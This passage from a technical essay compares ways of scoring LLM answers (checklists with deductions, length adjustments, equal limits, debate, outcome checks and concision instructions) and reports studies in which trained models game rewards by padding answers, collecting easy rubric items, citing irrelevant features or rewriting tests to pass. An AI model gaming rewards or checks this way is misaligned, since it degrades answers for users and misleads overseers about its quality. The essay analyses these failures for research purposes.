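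Some of the 30 repairs may still have worked. The standard is new and demanding, and a repair that slightly changes another feature may be worth having if answers improve overall. But the missing measurements are the ones that revealed the harm in the Llama experiment, and none of the surveyed works measured the trained policy's confidence. Measuring a few more features would not fully settle whether a repair worked, because a bias can move to a feature that nobody has thought to track. The choice of quality test also matters, since the strongest penalty would have looked like a success if Lamparth and colleagues had measured only length and MMLU accuracy.

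## Evaluator designs and how each handles long answers

A length penalty changes the score only after the evaluator has finished. Developers can also change the evaluator's task so that padding helps less. They can give the evaluator a checklist, hold all answers to the same length, let an opponent reply, test the result directly, or ask the evaluator to favor concise answers. Volume can still raise the score under each of these designs.

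### Checklists with deductions

In checklist scoring, an expert or a language model first lists what a good answer to the prompt should contain or avoid. An LLM judge then marks each item as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Because the judge checks for particular points, length alone should affect this score less than it would affect a single overall grade.

The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 items for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 items per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the total for all the items it meets, including the negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

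Negative points matter because a long answer has more room for mistakes. Suppose a checklist has ten items worth one point each. A long answer meets eight of them but makes four false statements, while a short answer meets seven and makes none. The long answer wins 8 to 7 without deductions, but loses 4 to 7 if each false statement takes off one point. Any deduction above a quarter of a point per false statement would reverse the result.

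The judge must also catch at least two of the four mistakes for the short answer to win. If it catches only one, the answers tie at 7. HealthBench's physicians wrote the negative items in advance, and an answer can be wrong in ways they did not foresee. A true but irrelevant statement loses no points unless an item forbids it. An answer can also make up for deductions by meeting more positive items. If the long answer met all ten and made only two false statements, it would score 8 and win again.

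A stricter rule prevents this for the worst mistakes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave an answer no points if it contained any of the safety-critical errors on their list. When they asked two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases, the score still rose by 5.8 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 Chinese characters. The models probably deserved some of this gain, since a detailed answer can include more of the evidence physicians wanted. The rule also had little effect on most answers because the listed errors were rare. In the cases based on real laboratory reports, the ten models tested avoided an average of 95.5 per cent of the possible penalty points.

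The nearest court practice is the Star Chamber's award of costs for needless matter.

### HealthBench's adjustment for length

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor built from clinicians' conversations with chatbots, adjusts its scores for length. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, give the formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

HealthBench Professional, scored on a 100-point scale, deducts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. Heo and colleagues also applied the formula to HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of the original HealthBench, where the deduction is 7.84 points. They had trained their own medical model, KMed-31B, partly on checklist rewards, and compared it with two leading general models.

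| Model | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |

Adjusting for length moved KMed-31B from first place to third on HealthBench Hard, because its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, against 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The top two models also changed places on HealthBench Professional. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted their own benchmark for length, the ranking did not change for the cases based on laboratory reports and changed only a little for the others. Adjustment matters more when one of the models has learned to write answers that satisfy checklists.

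The formula also adds points to answers shorter than 2,000 characters, so an empty answer that met no items would receive 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard. A model can therefore gain a little by leaving things out, and a steep length penalty can hide real differences in content. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of models on five health benchmarks, also uses the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, so more developers may soon have a reason to try to raise it.

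### How models exploit checklists

A model in training can learn which items in a reward are easiest to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training. The study edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them with the usual reward, which adds up separate items. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. An answer with both edits could therefore score more than six points higher than the original.

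The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical checklists. An LLM judge scored its answers' coverage of HealthBench's detailed items and, separately, whether the model made the right decision for the user, according to physicians' criteria held out of training.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Right decision for the user |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
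| Sum of separate items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of separate items, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the plain sum raised coverage by more than five points, but it cut the score for right decisions by more than half and made answers four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in verbose text.

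Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly improved the decisions, because the reward still gave credit for each item separately. Grouping the items helped more. When a group covers the whole decision about urgent care, a model gets no credit for mentioning hydration and fever charts if it leaves out when to call a doctor. A failure clause cancels the credit for a group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care, and extra material in that group cannot restore it. The model trained with failure clauses answered the fever question in about 5,300 characters and met both criteria.

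None of these rewards brought decisions back to the starting level. Even the best version still added up the groups, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The experiment used small models, and the damage depended on the task. In creative and practical writing, the same kind of training improved answers on the held-out criteria, perhaps because readers of an essay want the extra material.

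Heo and colleagues found a similar pattern when training KMed-31B. After 200 steps, the version rewarded item by item scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, and the version that received one score for the whole list scored 50.5. But the first version's answers were about twice as long. After the length adjustment it scored 3.8, far below the other version's 31.9 and also below the 15.7 for an empty answer. The length penalty must be very steep to rank an empty answer above answers that earned more than half of the available points. Still, an overall score probably helps, because a judge stops raising the score once further items make no difference to the answer as a whole.

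Better judges solve only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained some medical models with a weak judge and others with a strong one, then had three leading models check the newly credited items. The share of this credit that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. A common error was giving full credit for a two-part item when the answer met only one part.

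But even when the leading models applied the checklist themselves, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of prompts, whereas without the checklist they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. This is consistent with the checklists' heavy weighting towards what an answer includes. HealthBench is more balanced, but 76.1 per cent of its weight still rewards inclusion.

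*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing some rubric items at random at each training step, so that a model cannot rely on a fixed template. This makes it harder for the model to aim for particular items. But if all items have equal weight and the same number remain each time, an answer's average score over many draws equals its score on the full list. A long answer that mentions everything would therefore keep its advantage.

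Checklist training does not always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's answers averaged 683 tokens before training and 364 after training on a checklist reward. Answers from a model trained on human-written checklist items averaged 425. The starting model may have been so wordy that it could cut text and still meet most of the same checklist items. *Health-SCORE* warns that shorter answers do not rule out shortcuts.

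### Equal limits and matched lengths

A developer can set the same maximum length for every answer, or compare only answers of about equal length, as AdapAlpaca does. Both methods leave little difference in length to influence an evaluator who takes length as a sign of quality.

Giving two models the same length limit can make a comparison more informative, because a difference in permitted length cannot explain the result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave two trained models a limit of 2,048 tokens each and asked judges to compare their answers without knowing which model had written them. Excluding ties, the model trained with grouped items and failure clauses beat the one trained on separate items in 83 per cent of comparisons in medicine and 79 per cent in science.

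But a limit does not reward a model for stopping early. Two answers of 2,000 tokens can both be half padding, and a model can fill the space with whatever the evaluator rewards. Lawyers facing length limits did the same when they replaced phrases with acronyms to fit in more argument.

Limits are also hard for models to follow. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a debating system whose speeches have to fit a fixed time. Even an exact word count would not ensure this, because some words take longer to say than others, a weakness similar to that of page limits on briefs. The system therefore estimates the speaking time with speech software, changes the word budget and rewrites the speech until it fits.

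A length cap does the most harm when a complete answer has to cover several things. *MDIA* (2026) reports on a multi-agent AI system that answers the 525 cases in HealthBench Professional. Its answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47 out of 1, because they left out required items. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Appellate lawyers made the same argument about complex cases when they opposed the lower word limit, but their only evidence was examples of winning arguments they might have cut. The medical averages are better evidence, though the system may have written its shortest answers to particular kinds of question.

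The system's developers then capped answers at 3,000 characters. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627. However, if this score includes the benchmark's usual length adjustment, the shorter answers gained about 0.047 from the adjustment alone, so their content score must have fallen by about 0.036. In that case, the cap improved the published score while making the answers less complete.

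A developer could reduce this harm by setting a different limit for each prompt, but someone would have to decide, before seeing the answers, how much space each prompt needs. Appeal courts do much the same when they set one word limit for both sides' principal briefs and allow more for an unusually complex case.

### An opponent who replies

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors and irrelevant claims, so the judge does not have to find all of them without help. This could help separate the information explanation from the shortcut explanation, because a debater can point out when a paragraph in the opponent's argument adds no information.

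*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used three-round debates. The instructions set a word limit and told debaters not to end with a summary, since more rounds would follow. As the title states, debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models do so. This matters for training because the judge there is usually a model, and developers hope to use debate to supervise models more capable than the judge.

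Long arguments may also be harder for LLM judges to assess. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank arguments from an online debate collection and compared the rankings with the results of a formal method that works out which arguments survive attack. With basic instructions, the models did best on the shortest arguments and worse on longer ones, though they recovered slightly on the longest. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step reduced the problem. This is a loss of accuracy rather than a preference for long arguments, so it could help either side.

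Equal limits do not stop a debater from making many weak claims. Suppose each side has 500 words, a false claim takes 20 and a good rebuttal takes 60. One debater can make 25 false claims, and the other can answer only eight. If the judge treats the remaining 17 as accepted, the word limit has helped the debater who made them. A judge could instead ignore unsupported claims, much as the Seventh Circuit refuses to consider a "skeletal" argument. But then both debaters need room for support, and the judge has to recognise it.

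The evidence on how length affects debate verdicts is weak. A fixed word limit prevents one side from writing more than the other, so researchers can't tell from such debates how much extra length would have changed the verdicts. To find out, they would have to give extra words to one side in some debates and to the other side in others, and compare both with debates under equal limits. They would also need questions with known answers, because a more persuasive speech may be less accurate.

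This design resembles the exchange of briefs in an appeal.

### Checking the result itself

For some tasks, a program can check the result without judging the prose. It can run code against tests, compare a number with the known answer, or check every step of a formal proof. Adding needless lines to a false proof does not make it valid. Such checks are the strongest protection against padding, as long as they cover everything that matters.

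Many checks can be passed without a correct answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, accept an incorrect fix. Wang and colleagues list cases in which a model passes by rewriting the tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out the conditions under which training favours a hacked answer over a correct one that earns the same reward. None of these failures requires a long answer, but they make a passed test weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

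Arunkumar and colleagues also showed that padding can return when a program checks reasons as well as results. They used artificial security rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which ones matter to each decision. A model had to state the decision and cite the features behind it.

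The exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of necessary features that the model cited:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that three features determine a decision. A model that cites only those three gets a score of 1. If it cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, recall is still 1 but precision is 3/8, and the score falls to 0.55. A check that measured only recall would give both answers full marks.

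The researchers trained copies of a small model with the exact score and with several weaker checks. Before this training, the model's exact score was 0.73.

| What the check rewarded | Score on that check | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the right features and no others | same as exact score | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
| Citing enough features to guarantee the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Citing all the necessary features | 0.97 | 0.69 |
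| Stating the right decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In the second and third rows, the model learned to cite extra features, sometimes eight where three would do. Its word counts were close to those of the other runs, so neither a word limit nor a length penalty would have caught this padding. Checking only the decision did not encourage padding, but the model learned almost nothing about reasons from it. Nearly every answer was right, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal.

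The researchers repeated the experiment in ten runs with other models and settings. The model trained to cite enough features did worse than the one trained on the exact score in all ten, and clearly worse in seven, though the amount of damage varied. The task was artificial and had an unusually complete answer key, which developers will rarely have for medical advice or a legal argument.

Even a perfect check of the final result doesn't constrain the length of the reasoning unless the developer also penalizes length. Courts have little that resembles this design. A clerk can check a filing date or a word count, but no test can establish that a trial judge misread the law.

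### Asking the judge to value concision

The simplest change is to tell the judge that needless words make an answer worse. The judge could give a separate grade for concision, or weigh the benefit of each extra paragraph against the time it takes to read.

Capable models can detect when an answer has become less concise. The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical answers from 1 to 7, and after checklist training the grade for concision fell by 2.91 and the overall grade by 1.02. A developer who checked those grades would have seen that both fell while the checklist score rose.

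However, the experiment used the grades only to evaluate models, and apparently nobody has published a controlled test of training with an instruction to value concision. A policy could learn to satisfy that instruction too, for example by dropping caveats. Judges may also disagree about how much concision matters. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* asked two LLM judges to compare medical answers without a checklist, one preferred the untrained model's shorter answers in about 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent. Those answers differed in more than length, so concision may explain only part of the gap.

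A precise instruction may therefore work better than a general one. The physicians' requirement that urgent advice not be buried in verbose text describes a specific harm, so a judge can apply it without deciding how long a medical answer should be. A developer would have to write similar requirements for other tasks, and a model could still pad the parts of an answer that the requirements do not cover.

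A length penalty can account for the reader's time. At 260 words a minute and six characters a word, 1,000 extra characters take about 38 seconds to read. HealthBench Professional's adjustment subtracts 2.94 points for that time, while the version for HealthBench Hard subtracts 7.84, so the adjustment does not give a reader's time a consistent weight. A better penalty would depend on the reader and the situation, since 38 seconds matter more to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance than to a doctor planning next month's treatment. Borisov and colleagues also count the energy and money spent on producing unnecessary words, but neither depends on whether the reader found the words useful.

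A developer who subtracts the same amount for every extra second is in effect penalizing length. This could make a model overconfident and less accurate, as Lamparth and colleagues found. The counterpart in court is the Star Chamber's charge for extra sheets.

### The designs side by side

The ratings below cover only how well each design handles length. Outcome checks have the strongest evidence but fit the fewest tasks.

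| Design | Explanation it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist with deductions | Information: it gives credit for specified content | Moderate: several training experiments, mostly in medicine and with LLM judges | Models collect easy items, and the list misses unforeseen errors |
| Equal or matched lengths | Shortcut, and confounding when better models write more | Moderate for fair comparisons, weak for training | It can cut needed content and does not remove padding within the limit |
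| Debate with equal limits | Information and shortcut: an opponent can expose empty text | Weak on length | Weak claims take fewer words to make than to rebut, and weaker AI judges may not benefit |
| Check of the result | Shortcut: the prose does not affect the verdict | Strong where the check is complete | Few tasks have a complete check, and models exploit the gaps |
| Instruction or charge for concision | Shortcut: it counters a preference for length | Weak: judges notice lost concision, but training tests are lacking | It can reward leaving out caveats and necessary detail |
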